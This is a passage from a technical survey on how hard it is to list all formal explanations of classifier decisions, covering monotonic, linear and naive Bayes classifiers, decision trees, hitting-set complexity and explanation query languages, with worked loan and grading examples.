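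The number of checks is at most the product of the explanations' sizes, which is at most nᵏ. This is polynomial in n for any fixed k, but it grows quickly with k. If every explanation has five features, the search needs at most 25 checks with two known explanations and at most 9,765,625 with ten. Capdevielle and Cifuentes use a version of this search to find k minimal hitting sets that contain a given element. They recommend other methods for listing large numbers of hitting sets.

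### Why a list that grows with the classifier is hard to complete

The polynomial bound no longer applies when the number of known explanations grows with the number of features. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a decision by a monotonic classifier with n features has more than n/2 abductive explanations (Theorem 3). The problem is in NP because a list of that many explanations is a short proof, and one can verify each explanation with a few runs of the classifier per feature.

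To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they turn a logical formula into a classifier. The formula consists of clauses that must all be true, and each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. Suppose it has m variables. For each variable a, the classifier has two yes/no features: a, which stands for "a is true", and a′, which stands for "a is false". Replacing every "not a" in the formula with a′ gives a version without negations. The classifier returns 1 if either of these conditions holds:

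- for some variable a, both a and a′ are 1;
- the rewritten formula is true.

Neither condition contains a negation, so changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. The classifier is therefore monotonic. The instance has all 2m features set to 1, and its class is 1.

This decision has m obvious explanations, the pairs {a, a′}. One member of a pair would be enough on its own only if a single variable or negated variable appeared in every clause. The proof excludes such formulas because they are trivially satisfiable.

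Suppose there is one more explanation. It cannot contain a whole pair, because its other features would then be superfluous. Set the features in this explanation to 1 and all others to 0. The classifier must still return 1, and no pair is complete, so the rewritten formula must be true. We can satisfy the original formula by making each variable true if its unprimed feature is in the explanation, and false otherwise.

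Conversely, an assignment that satisfies the formula selects one feature from each pair. Fixing these features makes every clause true, so the set passes. It contains no complete pair, so deleting its unneeded features gives an explanation that is not among the first m. The decision therefore has more than m explanations exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Rewriting the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)" gives "(a or b) and (a′ or b′)", which has the same structure as the couple's loan. Its explanations are {a, a′}, {b, b′}, {a, b′} and {a′, b}. The last two correspond to the original formula's two satisfying assignments. Adding the clauses "(a or not b)" and "(not a or b)" to the original makes it impossible to satisfy, and only {a, a′} and {b, b′} remain as explanations.

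This classifier also shows why the theorem doesn't contradict the polynomial bound for fixed k. An auditor who knows the m pairs and applies the extended test must choose one feature from each pair to leave free. Each combination of choices corresponds to one true/false assignment of the variables, so the test tries all 2ᵐ assignments. That means 1,024 checks for 20 features (10 pairs), but about 10¹⁵ for 100 features (50 pairs), which would take about 36 years at a million checks per second.

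Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that a method with polynomial delay is unlikely to exist for monotonic classifiers. Their theorem rules out even output-polynomial time, unless P = NP. One could run an output-polynomial method for as long as it would need to list m explanations. If it finished, one could count the explanations, and if it was still running, there would be more than m. This would settle in polynomial time whether the formula can be true.

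A small change to the construction shows why relevant features are hard to find for monotonic classifiers, even though necessary ones are easy to find. Huang and colleagues add one more feature and let the rewritten formula count only if that feature is 1. Every explanation except the pairs then includes the new feature, so it is relevant exactly when the formula can be true.

### Listing all explanations with a SAT solver

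Since no method is fast in every case, Marques-Silva and colleagues use a SAT solver to keep track of which combinations of features remain to be examined. The solver's formula has one variable per feature, which records whether the feature is free or fixed. At first the formula has no clauses, so any split into free and fixed features satisfies it. The method then repeats these steps:

1. The SAT solver finds a split that satisfies all the clauses so far.
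2. Two runs of the classifier check whether the fixed features guarantee the decision.
3. If they do, the method deletes superfluous features to get an abductive explanation, and adds a clause that requires at least one of its features to be free from now on.
4. If they don't, the free features can change the decision. The method reduces them to a contrastive explanation, and adds a clause that requires at least one of its features to be fixed.

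It stops when the solver reports that no split satisfies all the clauses. For the student, this happens on the fourth call.

| Call | Free features in the split | Lowest and highest grade | New explanation | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Homework | A, A | abductive: {quiz, exam} | quiz or exam is free |
| 2 | Quiz, project | C, A | contrastive: {quiz} | quiz is fixed |
| 3 | Exam, homework | E, A | contrastive: {exam} | exam is fixed |
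| 4 | No split exists | | | |

The three clauses contradict each other, which proves that both lists are complete. Suppose that an abductive explanation Z were missing, and consider the split that fixes the features in Z and frees all others. No known abductive explanation lies inside Z, so each has at least one free feature. Fixing the features in Z guarantees the decision, so each known contrastive explanation has at least one fixed feature. The split would then satisfy every clause, but the solver found that no split does. The same argument works for a missing contrastive explanation, with the split that frees exactly its features.

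Counting the 16 splits of the four features confirms this. The clause for {quiz, exam} excludes the 4 that fix both of those features, and the other two clauses exclude the remaining 12, which free at least one of them.

The method calls the SAT solver once per explanation of either kind, plus once at the end. Every call is an NP-complete problem, but Marques-Silva and colleagues say that even hundreds of features and tens of thousands of explanations are well within the reach of SAT solvers. The formulas are also of a special kind, because the last call only has to confirm that two lists are each other's minimal hitting sets. The best known method for this check takes quasi-polynomial time. Kobayashi and colleagues observe that if the check were coNP-hard in the usual sense, every problem in NP could be solved in quasi-polynomial time.

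The greater risk is that the contrastive list is very long. In the classifier built from a formula that cannot be true, the only abductive explanations are the m pairs, and each choice of one feature from every pair is a contrastive explanation. With 40 features, the method may find all 20 abductive explanations early, but it must list 1,048,576 contrastive ones before the solver can confirm that nothing is missing. The bank with 20 either-or conditions has the opposite imbalance.

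The proof of completeness also depends on the classifier being monotonic. If a faulty grading program gave an A for every homework mark except those between 6 and 7, the runs at 0 and 10 would both return an A, and the check would pass when it should fail. The explanation software could also contain errors. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), research on certifying computed explanations began with monotonic classifiers, and verifying the answers to other questions about explanations remains future work.

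### How many explanations there were in practice

Marques-Silva and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers. One was a neural network that a tool called COMET had made monotonic, applied to data on cars' fuel consumption. The other was an ensemble of trees, applied to a monotonic part of the Pima diabetes dataset. They found every explanation for each instance they tried, averaging 2.35 explanations across 100 instances of the car data and 9.09 across 69 instances of the diabetes data. Running the classifiers took more than 99.5% of the time in both cases, so the SAT solver took almost none.

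These averages appear to count abductive and contrastive explanations together, because the same 69 diabetes instances average 5.64 abductive explanations in a second experiment. If so, at least 65 of the 100 car instances have a single abductive explanation, since every instance also has at least one contrastive explanation. In the second experiment, 39 instances from a bankruptcy dataset averaged 1.03 abductive explanations, or 40 in total, so one instance had two and the others had one each.

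The experiments provide little evidence about long lists, because the classifiers had few features. Finding one explanation takes two runs per feature, so the 16 runs reported for the diabetes data imply eight features, and the 24 for the bankruptcy data imply twelve. With eight features, there can be at most 70 abductive explanations, the number of ways to choose four features from eight.

The second experiment also compared the method with Anchor, a heuristic tool that looks for feature values that keep the class the same for most sampled inputs. Anchor's explanation was wrong for 25 of the 39 bankruptcy instances (64.1%) and 13 of the 69 diabetes instances (18.8%). "Wrong" here means that some possible input matched the explanation but got a different class. This is a stricter standard than Anchor aims for, but an auditor who reads its output as a guarantee would be misled in all 38 cases.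 One sufficiency check is enough to detect such an error, without the full list of explanations. Anchor also needed more runs of the classifier, averaging 1,217 per explanation on the bankruptcy data and 2,967 on the diabetes data. The two methods' explanations were about equally long.

### Linear and naive Bayes classifiers

A naive Bayes classifier multiplies probabilities, one for each feature. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so methods for linear classifiers, which compare a total with a threshold, also work for naive Bayes. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows that one can list all explanations for these classifiers with polynomial delay.

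When an instance's total is above the threshold, the margin is the difference between them. Let δᵢ be the most that the total can fall if only feature i is free. A set of features passes the sufficiency check exactly when the δs of the features outside it add up to less than the margin. To find a smallest explanation, one fixes the features with the largest δs until the remaining δs add up to less than the margin. Most of the computation is sorting the features.

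One of the paper's examples is a naive Bayes classifier that predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from which of four stations they like. For one listener, it predicts "young" with a margin of 2.56, and the δs are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49. Freeing the last two features can lower the total by at most 2.49, which is less than the margin, so {1,2} is an explanation. The uniqueness test frees one feature at a time, so a feature in a linear classifier is necessary exactly when its δ is at least as large as the margin. Features 1 and 2 both meet this condition, so {1,2} is the only explanation.

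To list all explanations, the method goes through the features from the largest δ to the smallest and tries both fixing and freeing each one. The δs of the fixed features must add up to more than a target, which is the sum of all δs minus the margin. The method outputs a set as soon as its sum exceeds the target, and skips any branch that could not exceed the target even with all the remaining features fixed.

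Suppose the δs are 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the margin is 7, so the target is also 7. Fixing features 1 and 2 gives 9, so {1,2} is the first output. Freeing feature 2 and fixing 3 gives 8, so {1,3} is next. If features 2 and 3 are both free, features 1 and 4 give at most 7, which does not exceed the target, so the search skips this branch. If feature 1 is free, only {2,3,4} exceeds the target, with a sum of 9.

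Sorting the features ensures that every output is an abductive explanation, because the last feature fixed has the smallest δ in the set. Without it, the sum did not exceed the target, and removing any other feature would lower the sum at least as much. The skipping rule ensures that every branch the search enters leads to at least one explanation, so after the initial sorting, the wait for each new explanation is proportional to the number of features. The search finds every explanation before it ends.

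Linear classifiers are also monotonic, once one reverses the features with negative weights, but they cannot represent the rules that make the general problem hard. Even the couple's loan is not linear, because {1,3} and {2,4} pass the sufficiency check while {1,2} and {3,4} fail it. If it were linear, the four δs would have to add up to more than twice the target for the first two sets to pass, which contradicts the other two sets failing.

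A list of explanations can be long even when it is fast to produce. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 datasets and tried to list up to a million explanations for each of 94,174 instances. The average was about 29,200 explanations per instance, though some instances had only one and others reached the limit. The program took 0.23 seconds per instance on average and at most 12 seconds. An older method, which first converts the classifier into a decision diagram, finished this conversion for only 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

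## Decision trees: listing every explanation

A decision tree classifies an input by applying one test at a time. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the class. A monotonic classifier can have an enormous number of contrastive explanations, which can take a long time to find. A decision tree has at most one per leaf, and a program can find them all quickly. The hard part is turning them into abductive explanations.

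### Reading contrastive explanations off the leaves

*Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees*, by Bounia, Goliot and Chafik, uses the example of a small decision tree for bank loans. The tree has four yes/no features: the applicant has no permanent contract (1), is over 50 (2), earns less than 35,000 a year (3) and has not repaid a previous loan (4). It refuses an applicant for whom all four are true.

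Five leaves of the tree approve the loan. The table shows the answers that lead to each of them and the features on which those answers differ from the applicant's.

| Answers that lead to approval | Features that would have to change |
|---|---|
| Permanent contract, 50 or under | {1,2} |
| Permanent contract, over 50, higher income | {1,3} |
| No permanent contract, 50 or under, higher income | {2,3} |
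| No permanent contract, over 50, higher income, loan repaid | {3,4} |
| No permanent contract, over 50, lower income, loan repaid | {4} |

Changing feature 4 is enough by itself, so {3,4} is not minimal. The other four sets are the contrastive explanations.

The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of this list. Each must contain feature 4 to hit {4}, and two of the first three features, because a set with only one of them would miss the pair formed by the other two. The explanations are {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. The unpaid loan is necessary, while age is relevant but not necessary.

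People often explain a tree's decision by reading out the path from the first question to the leaf. This applicant's path tests all four features, one more than any of the explanations needs.

To list the contrastive explanations for a decision tree's output, a program collects one set of features for each leaf with a different class, then deletes any set that contains another. This finds every contrastive explanation because an input with a different class must end at one of those leaves, and each leaf contributes at most one. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) and *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) independently prove that the method finds them all in polynomial time. It also works with numerical features and more than two classes, in which case a leaf's set consists of the features whose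 values fail some test on the way to it.

The hardness proof for monotonic classifiers doesn't carry over to trees because of this limit on contrastive explanations. A tree for one of the classifiers in that proof would need at least as many leaves as the classifier has contrastive explanations, so it could be very large.

### Small trees with many explanations

Audemard and colleagues show with two constructions that a short list of contrastive explanations can have a very large number of minimal hitting sets.

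The first is a lopsided tree. It asks about one feature, and if the answer is no, a single further question settles the class. If the answer is yes, the tree continues with the same pattern on new features. Take an instance for which every answer is yes. At each step, an explanation must fix either the main feature or the one in the side question, so each step doubles the number of explanations. With n features there are 2^((n−1)/2) explanations, all of the same size. For 39 features, that is 524,288 explanations with 20 features each. (The paper's proposition gives the smaller number 2^√(n−1), but its proof leads to this one.)

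The other construction is a full tree, in which every path has the same number of questions and every question concerns a different feature. The last question on each path leads to approval if the answer is yes and refusal if it is no. Again, take an instance for which every answer is yes, and let a(d) be its number of explanations when each path has d questions. In a tree with one more question per path, there are two ways to build an explanation:

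- Fix the feature in the first question. Only the half of the tree that the instance enters then has to guarantee approval, which gives a(d) explanations.
- Leave that feature free. Both halves must then guarantee approval, and any explanation for one half can go with any explanation for the other, which gives a(d)² explanations.

So a(d+1) = a(d)² + a(d), which gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 for trees with one to six questions per path. The last number is for a tree with 63 features. The same decision has only 32 contrastive explanations, one for each refusal leaf.

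Audemard and colleagues overstate the result when they say that every instance of the full tree has this many explanations. If the half of the tree that an instance doesn't enter would have refused it, fixing the instance's values there cannot guarantee approval, so the a(d)² explanations don't exist for that instance. The number does grow this fast for the instance with all answers yes, which is enough to show that a shallow tree can have millions of explanations.

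### How many explanations real trees give

Audemard and colleagues also counted explanations in trees trained on 90 datasets, with no limit on depth. They published detailed results for 12 of them, chosen from those with many instances or features, so the counts are probably higher than usual. The table shows six of these 12. "Conditions" is the average number of different yes/no tests in a tree.

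| Dataset | Conditions | Contrastive explanations: median, largest | Abductive explanations: median, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 46 | 13, 33 | 16, 444 |
| Contraceptive | 89 | 21, 52 | 20.5, 4,272 |
| Recidivism | 148 | 54, 145 | 10,387, 9.7 million |
| Spambase | 265 | 50, 107 | 15,712, 2.5 billion |
| MNIST, digits 3 and 8 | 251 | 62, 107 | 14.8 million, 16.9 trillion |
| Lending loan | 1,131 | 157, 311 | 459 trillion, over a trillion trillion |

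No decision in the 12 datasets had more than 470 contrastive explanations. But one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 abductive explanations, and some of them differed from each other in many pixels.

There were too many explanations to list, so the researchers counted them by translating the hitting-set problem into a logical formula with exactly one satisfying assignment per explanation. They then converted the formula into a circuit that makes the assignments easy to count. The conversion can take exponential time in the worst case, but the median time was at most a second for 87 of the 90 datasets. For the other three, between 15% and 34% of instances exceeded a limit of 100 seconds. The PyXAI software library has a function that counts a tree's explanations.

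Huang and colleagues found far fewer explanations. They trained trees with at most six questions per path on 34 datasets and listed every explanation for each instance they tested. No decision had more than 38 abductive explanations or 21 contrastive ones, and listing them all never took more than a tenth of a second.

Both studies used the Adult dataset of census records. The largest number of abductive explanations for a decision was 11 in Huang and colleagues' study and over a trillion trillion in Audemard and colleagues'. The trees had 83 and about 12,900 nodes respectively, but size alone cannot explain the gap. Huang and colleagues use the dataset's 12 original features, which allow at most 924 explanations per decision, however large the tree. Audemard and colleagues treat every condition in the tree as a separate feature, so "over 30" and "over 40" count as two features, and their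 Adult trees have nearly 3,000 features.

The number of explanations therefore depends heavily on what counts as a feature. The original features suit an auditor who wants to know whether age played a part, and they keep the list short. Conditions give more general explanations, since "over 30" applies to many more people than "exactly 38". But if a program treats conditions as independent, it also allows for impossible people, such as someone over 40 but not over 30. Its explanations still guarantee the decision, but they may include unnecessary conditions. Huang and colleagues therefore insist that a program handle all the conditions on one original feature together.

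### Another explanation for the tree, or for one applicant

In *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, de Colnet and Marquis (2023) studied how hard it is to extend a partial list of explanations or confirm that it is complete. They found that this is easy for a decision tree as a whole but may be hard for a single instance.

A prime implicant of a class is a set of feature values that guarantees the class, with no superfluous values. The abductive explanations of an instance are the prime implicants of its class that match its values. For a decision tree, an algorithm can list all prime implicants of a class in incremental polynomial time. The same is true of decision-DNNF circuits, which are like trees except that branches can merge and a question can split into independent parts.

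The method relies on every prime implicant of a subtree carrying over to the larger tree, sometimes with one added condition. If the prime implicant also guarantees the class in the parent node's other subtree, it carries over unchanged. Otherwise, it becomes a prime implicant of the larger tree once we add the answer to the parent node's question that leads to its own subtree. A subtree therefore never has more prime implicants than the whole tree.

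To check whether a list is complete, the program works out which prime implicants of each subtree the list accounts for, and repeats this down the tree. It looks for a subtree whose list is empty, or for two complete lists whose entries combine into a prime implicant missing from the list above. When it finds either, it takes the missing prime implicant back up the tree, adding answers where necessary.

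When explaining a single instance, explanations found lower in the circuit can disappear higher up. de Colnet and Marquis give an example in which a circuit determines whether a creature with a given combination of features exists in Tolkien's Middle-earth. The instance is an evil, large, bearded creature without pointed ears. The branch for creatures that are not evil has two explanations that match its other features: {large, no pointed ears} and {beard, no pointed ears}. The second holds in the full circuit only with "not evil" added, which does not match this creature. The expanded set is still a prime implicant of the circuit, but the instance has just one explanation.

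The loss can be much greater. Consider a tree that first tests a feature z. If z is false, it continues with the lopsided tree on 39 features. If z is true, it tests the same 39 features in turn and approves only if all of them are true. For an instance with all 40 features true, the only explanation consists of those 39 features, because the tree could refuse if any of them were free. But the lopsided branch has 524,288 explanations, and a program that works upwards from the leaves would compute all of them and then discard them. The computation would not be wasted if the goal were to list all prime implicants, because each of these explanations would appear in the list with "z is false" added.

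This shows only that one method can fail. To show that the problem itself may be hard, de Colnet and Marquis turn any collection of sets into a decision tree. For each set, the tree refuses the input in which exactly the features in that set are 0. It approves every other input. The tree needs at most one question per feature for each refused input, so it stays small.

For the instance in which every feature is 1, fixing some features guarantees approval exactly when every refused input has a 0 in at least one of them. This happens exactly when the fixed features include a member of every set in the collection, so the abductive explanations are the collection's minimal hitting sets. In graph theory, the collection is called a hypergraph and its minimal hitting sets are called minimal transversals.

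For the collection {1,2} and {3,4}, the tree refuses (0,0,1,1) and (1,1,0,0). The explanations for (1,1,1,1) are {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, the same four as for the couple's loan. The tree has 12 prime implicants for approval. One of the other eight is "feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0", which rules out both refused inputs but doesn't match (1,1,1,1).

A method that lists every explanation of a decision tree's decision in output-polynomial time would therefore also list minimal hitting sets in output-polynomial time. The reverse also holds, because a program can read the contrastive explanations off the leaves and pass them to a hitting-set method. The two problems are equally hard up to a polynomial factor.

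Restricting which features may appear can also make a problem harder. An auditor may ask whether any combination of income and contract type is enough to guarantee approval. De Colnet and Marquis prove that this kind of question is NP-hard even for decision trees, because there may be exponentially many combinations of values to try. For a particular applicant, the values are known, so one sufficiency check gives the answer.

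### How hard it is to list minimal hitting sets

Fredman and Khachiyan published the best known method for listing minimal hitting sets in 1996. It takes quasi-polynomial time. Huang and colleagues point out that it can list a tree's abductive explanations, since the list of contrastive explanations is available from the start.

The lower bound that Kobayashi and colleagues proved under the Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out more than output-polynomial time. If the hypothesis held, no algorithm could list minimal hitting sets, or check that a list is complete, in time

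N^o(√(log N / log log N)),

where N is the combined size of the two lists. The "o" means that the exponent grows more slowly than the square root. The exponent for the best known method grows like log N / log log N without the square root, so a gap remains between the two bounds.

The proof, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found, starts with a logical formula with n variables and at most three per clause. It divides the variables into blocks and creates one element for every way of assigning values to a block. It then builds a collection of sets with two kinds of minimal hitting sets. The large ones contain one element from each block and correspond to the formula's satisfying assignments. The others are small enough to list in advance by trying every small combination. Finding a minimal hitting set not on this list therefore means finding a satisfying assignment.

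The proof for monotonic classifiers uses a similar idea, but the classifier in that proof is small because it doesn't list its contrastive explanations. For decision trees, both lists must be written out, and their size can reach about 2^(n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3)). This grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential, so the proof needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

The translation into trees increases the size only polynomially, so the same bound would apply to listing the abductive explanations of one decision by a tree. The bound would not affect finding a single explanation, testing whether it is the only one, or listing all prime implicants of the tree. Polynomial-time or incremental polynomial-time methods exist for these three tasks.

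The hypothesis turned out to be false, but refuting it requires only an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) time. By the construction, an output-polynomial method for trees would solve such formulas in time 2^O(n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3)), which could be much faster. If no algorithm can solve them that fast, an output-polynomial method for trees is still impossible. Kobayashi and colleagues leave open whether P ≠ NP is enough to rule one out.

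*Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman--Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (2026) avoids such assumptions by considering only the two methods from 1996. Both check whether two lists are each other's minimal hitting sets by splitting the problem into smaller ones. The bounds below are on the number of these smaller problems in the worst case.

| Method | At most | At least, for some inputs |
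|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | N^O(log² N) | N^Ω(log N) |
| Algorithm B | N^O(log N / log log N) | N^Ω(√(log N / log log N)) |

Neither method runs in polynomial time. Each run of Algorithm A amounts to a decision tree for the function that the two lists describe. This function can be written as a polynomial to which each leaf contributes at most one product of factors z and 1−z. At a certain complex number z, both factors have absolute value 1, so the polynomial's absolute value is at most the number of leaves. For the functions used in the proof, that absolute value is very large, so the tree must have very many leaves.

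These lower bounds matter mainly for long lists. One example has 128 features, with 16,384 sets in one list and 32,768 in the other. Algorithm A provably needs at least 88,574 calls for it, which a computer can make easily. For the next example, which has 512 features and more than three billion sets in total, it needs at least 1.6 × 10²⁰ calls. The bounds apply to the two methods as originally published, without reusing results from repeated calls. A different algorithm could be faster.

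Listing is also easier when every contrastive explanation is short. According to *Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs* (Mary, 2026), minimal hitting sets can be listed in incremental polynomial time if the sets to be hit have a bounded number of elements. Many real trees have short contrastive explanations. In the 12 datasets from Audemard and colleagues, the median contrastive explanation has between two and four conditions, and the largest has 16. But the exponent in the running time grows with the size limit, so a limit of 16 may not help much in practice. Mary also proves that polynomial delay is impossible with sets of up to four elements, but the proof assumes a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted along with the original.

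### A few hundred explanations or a few million

Suppose the two lists contain 300 sets in total. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, the formula for Algorithm B gives about five million steps per test. Each new explanation takes one test, so a computer can easily complete the list. With a million sets, the formula gives about 5 × 10²⁷ steps per test. These figures are worst-case limits, and according to the paper on unconditional bounds, working versions of both algorithms run much faster than their limits.

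Huang and colleagues instead use the SAT-based method described earlier for monotonic classifiers. With a tree, a program can give the solver all the contrastive explanations at the start. Each call to the solver then leads to a new abductive explanation, except the last call, which shows that none is missing.

When a decision has very many explanations, the main obstacle to listing them is their number. At one explanation per millisecond, listing them all would take about 54 minutes for the full tree with six questions per path and about 15 years for the handwritten digit. Bounia and colleagues note that millions of explanations would be of no practical use to a person.

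An auditor can often work from the contrastive list instead, which a program can search without first listing the abductive explanations. An abductive explanation that avoids certain features exists exactly when no contrastive explanation consists only of those features. For example, the refused applicant has an explanation that doesn't mention age, because {2} is not on the contrastive list. But {1,2} is, so every explanation includes age or contract type.

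## Choosing by size, coverage or stated preference

Nobody can read millions of explanations, so an auditor may rank them and read only the best one or two. How hard those are to find depends on the preference order.

### A query language that can ask for another explanation

Researchers usually write a separate algorithm for each kind of explanation. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a query language similar to those for databases. The user describes the explanation they want, and one general method finds it with a SAT solver.

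The language covers classifiers with yes/no features and two classes. Its basic objects are partial instances, which give values to some features and leave the others open. Users build queries from four statements:

- x ⊆ y: y contains every feature value in x.
- x ≼ y: x fixes at most as many features as y.
- AllPos(x): the classifier approves every input that matches x.
- AllNeg(x): the classifier refuses every input that matches x.

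The last two are the sufficiency check for each class. The first two don't involve the classifier at all.

An older language, FOIL, could not compare sizes and could not express "smallest explanation", even for decision trees. Suppose a classifier approves an input if every feature in the first of two blocks is 1, or every feature in the second is. An input of all 1s then has two explanations, one per block. The second block is a smallest explanation only if it is no longer than the first. But for any FOIL formula, two blocks of equal length can be so long that adding one feature to the second does not change the formula's result.

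Opt-FOIL is the part of ExplAIner that computes explanations. A query has the form min[condition, order] and returns a partial instance x that is minimal under the order among those that meet the condition. If the condition is "x is sufficient for the decision on u", ordering by set inclusion gives an abductive explanation, and ordering by size gives a smallest one.

To ask for a second explanation when u₁ is already known, the user adds one requirement:

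min[x is sufficient for the decision on u, and x does not contain u₁; set inclusion].

Any result X is a true abductive explanation. If X had a superfluous feature, removing it would leave a sufficient set that still doesn't contain u₁. That set would meet the condition and rank above X, which is impossible. If no set meets the condition, u₁ is the only explanation, because any other abductive explanation would meet it.

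For the first couple's loan, nine sets of features are sufficient, and four of them contain {1,3}. The best of the remaining five are {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, and the query returns one of these. For the refused couple, whose only explanation is {3,4}, the query correctly returns nothing. A query that required only that x differ from {3,4} would have returned {1,3,4} or {2,3,4}, each of which includes an unnecessary salary.

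### How many SAT calls a query takes

Arenas and colleagues prove that any Opt-FOIL query takes at most a polynomial number of SAT calls, as long as the sufficiency check takes polynomial time. The method first uses the solver to check whether anything meets the condition. If so, it builds an example one feature at a time, which takes at most 2n further calls for n features. It then checks for a better example, builds one if it exists, and repeats until there is none.

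This is fast only if the chain of improvements is short. With set inclusion or size, each improvement removes at least one feature, so there are at most n. Other orders that the language can define also have short chains, because ⊆ and ≼ treat all features alike. Suppose a chain contained two partial instances with the same number of 0s and the same number of 1s. Some reshuffling of the features would turn the worse one into the better one. Repeating that reshuffling would give a further improvement each time, but would eventually lead back to the first instance, which would then be better than itself. So no pair of counts can occur twice in a chain, and with 20 features a chain contains at most 231 partial instances. An order can also single out particular features if the user supplies them as extra input, in which case the limit is higher but still polynomial.

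The result covers decision trees and a broad class of circuits called d-DNNF, which includes the decision-DNNF circuits from the previous section. It also covers logical formulas with at most two variables per clause, and Horn formulas, whose clauses are rules with several conditions and at most one conclusion. Satisfiability is easy to decide for both kinds of formula. The result also applies to monotonic classifiers with yes/no features, but generally not to random forests or neural networks.

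*A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) presents an earlier version of the language, along with a working program that handled trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. The program could not run every query the language allows, because some have no known efficient translation for a SAT solver. Arenas and colleagues leave listing and ranking several explanations for future work.

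When explanations are compared by set inclusion, an auditor doesn't need the SAT solver, because the uniqueness test from the section on monotonic classifiers finds a second explanation with a polynomial number of checks. The idea behind that test also works for other orders. Any second explanation lacks at least one feature of the first, so an auditor can ban each feature of the first in turn, find the best explanation without it, and keep the best result. If the first explanation has five features, this takes five searches. So the next-best explanation is easy to find whenever the best one is easy to find with some features banned.

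### The smallest explanation and the next smallest

An explanation with no superfluous features can still be much longer than the shortest one. Suppose a classifier with 20 features approves if feature 1 is 1, or if the other 19 are all 1. For an input of all 1s, feature 1 alone is an explanation, but a search that tries to drop feature 1 first ends with the other 19.

For a decision tree, a smallest explanation is a smallest hitting set of the contrastive list. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, and de Colnet and Marquis's translation of sets into trees shows that the problem is just as hard for trees. A simple approximation repeatedly chooses the feature that hits the most contrastive explanations not yet hit. With m contrastive explanations, the result is at most 1 + ln m times as long as the smallest explanation. For 470 contrastive explanations, the largest number in the 12 datasets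 from the previous section, the result is at most about seven times as long.

*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves that even roughly estimating the size of the smallest explanation is NP-hard under a weaker guarantee, where the class only has to stay the same for a given share of the matching inputs. For any small ε, it is hard to distinguish between two kinds of tree with n features. In one, some set of n^ε features keeps the class the same for a share 1−ε of matching inputs. In the other, no set with fewer than n − n^ε features does so even for a share ε. With 10,000 features and ε = ¼, n^ε is 10 and n − n^ε is 9,990.

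These are worst cases, and a SAT solver may still find a smallest explanation quickly. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) shows that for decision trees a logarithmic number of calls to the solver is enough, with or without the weaker guarantee. For classifiers in general, finding a smallest explanation requires solving hitting-set problems, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). A program typically finds a smallest set that hits every contrastive explanation found so far, then checks whether that set is sufficient. If it is, no smaller set can be sufficient, because every sufficient set must hit all the contrastive explanations. If it isn't, the check produces a new contrastive explanation, and the program tries again.

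Finding the next smallest explanation takes about as many calls as finding the smallest, since the program only has to exclude sets that contain a known explanation. But knowing the smallest doesn't make finding the next one easier in the worst case. The construction in the section on diagnosis, which uses the extra features s and r, adds only two questions to a tree and makes {s} a smallest explanation. The next smallest consists of r and a smallest explanation from the original tree, which is NP-hard to find.

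Deciding whether a smallest explanation is the only one of its size is also NP-hard for trees, even though checking a proposed alternative is easy. The proof starts with a collection of sets in which every hitting set has at least k elements. Deciding whether one has exactly k is already NP-hard. The proof then adds k new elements and replaces each set with k copies, adding the i-th new element to the i-th copy. The k new elements hit every copy, and any hitting set that omits one of them must hit all the original sets using original elements, which takes at least k. The new elements therefore form a smallest hitting set, and a second one of size k exists exactly when the original collection has a hitting set of that size.

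### Linear models that can decline to decide

The smallest explanation for a linear classifier's decision is easy to find by fixing the features with the largest effects until the decision is certain. Banning each of those features in turn then gives the next smallest explanation. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) studies models that can also decline to decide. Such a model approves if the score is above an upper threshold, refuses if it is below a lower one, and passes the cases in between to a person.

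For an approved or refused applicant, the old method works with a different threshold. For an applicant whom the model passes on, an explanation has to keep the score between two thresholds, and a feature may help with one much more than with the other. Suppose the highest possible score is 2 points too high and the lowest is 2 points too low. Fixing feature 1 lowers the highest score by 4, fixing feature 2 raises the lowest by 4, and fixing feature 3 does both by 3. Feature 3 alone is enough, but a method that starts with the largest effect picks feature 1 or 2 first.

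Fernandes and Rocha therefore write the problem as an integer program, in which a yes/no variable for each feature records whether to fix it. Such programs are NP-hard in general, but these were quick to solve. The researchers used logistic regression models on ten datasets to compare their method with an older one that only removes superfluous features. For the three images of the digits 3 and 8 that the model left unclassified, the new method took 0.17 seconds on average and the old one 65 seconds. The new method's explanations for these images averaged 533 of the 784 pixels, and the old one's 573. For the 38 images that the model did classify, the averages were 253 pixels with the new method and 361 with the old.

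For the 38 heart patients on whom the model abstained, the supposedly smallest explanations averaged 6.84 features, while the older method's averaged 6.61. That should be impossible, because a smallest explanation is never longer than another explanation of the same decision. Either at least one of the programs made mistakes or the two applied different conditions.

Even the smallest explanations in this study are often long. An explanation with 533 pixels is correct and as short as possible, but hardly easier to read than the image.

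### When features constrain each other

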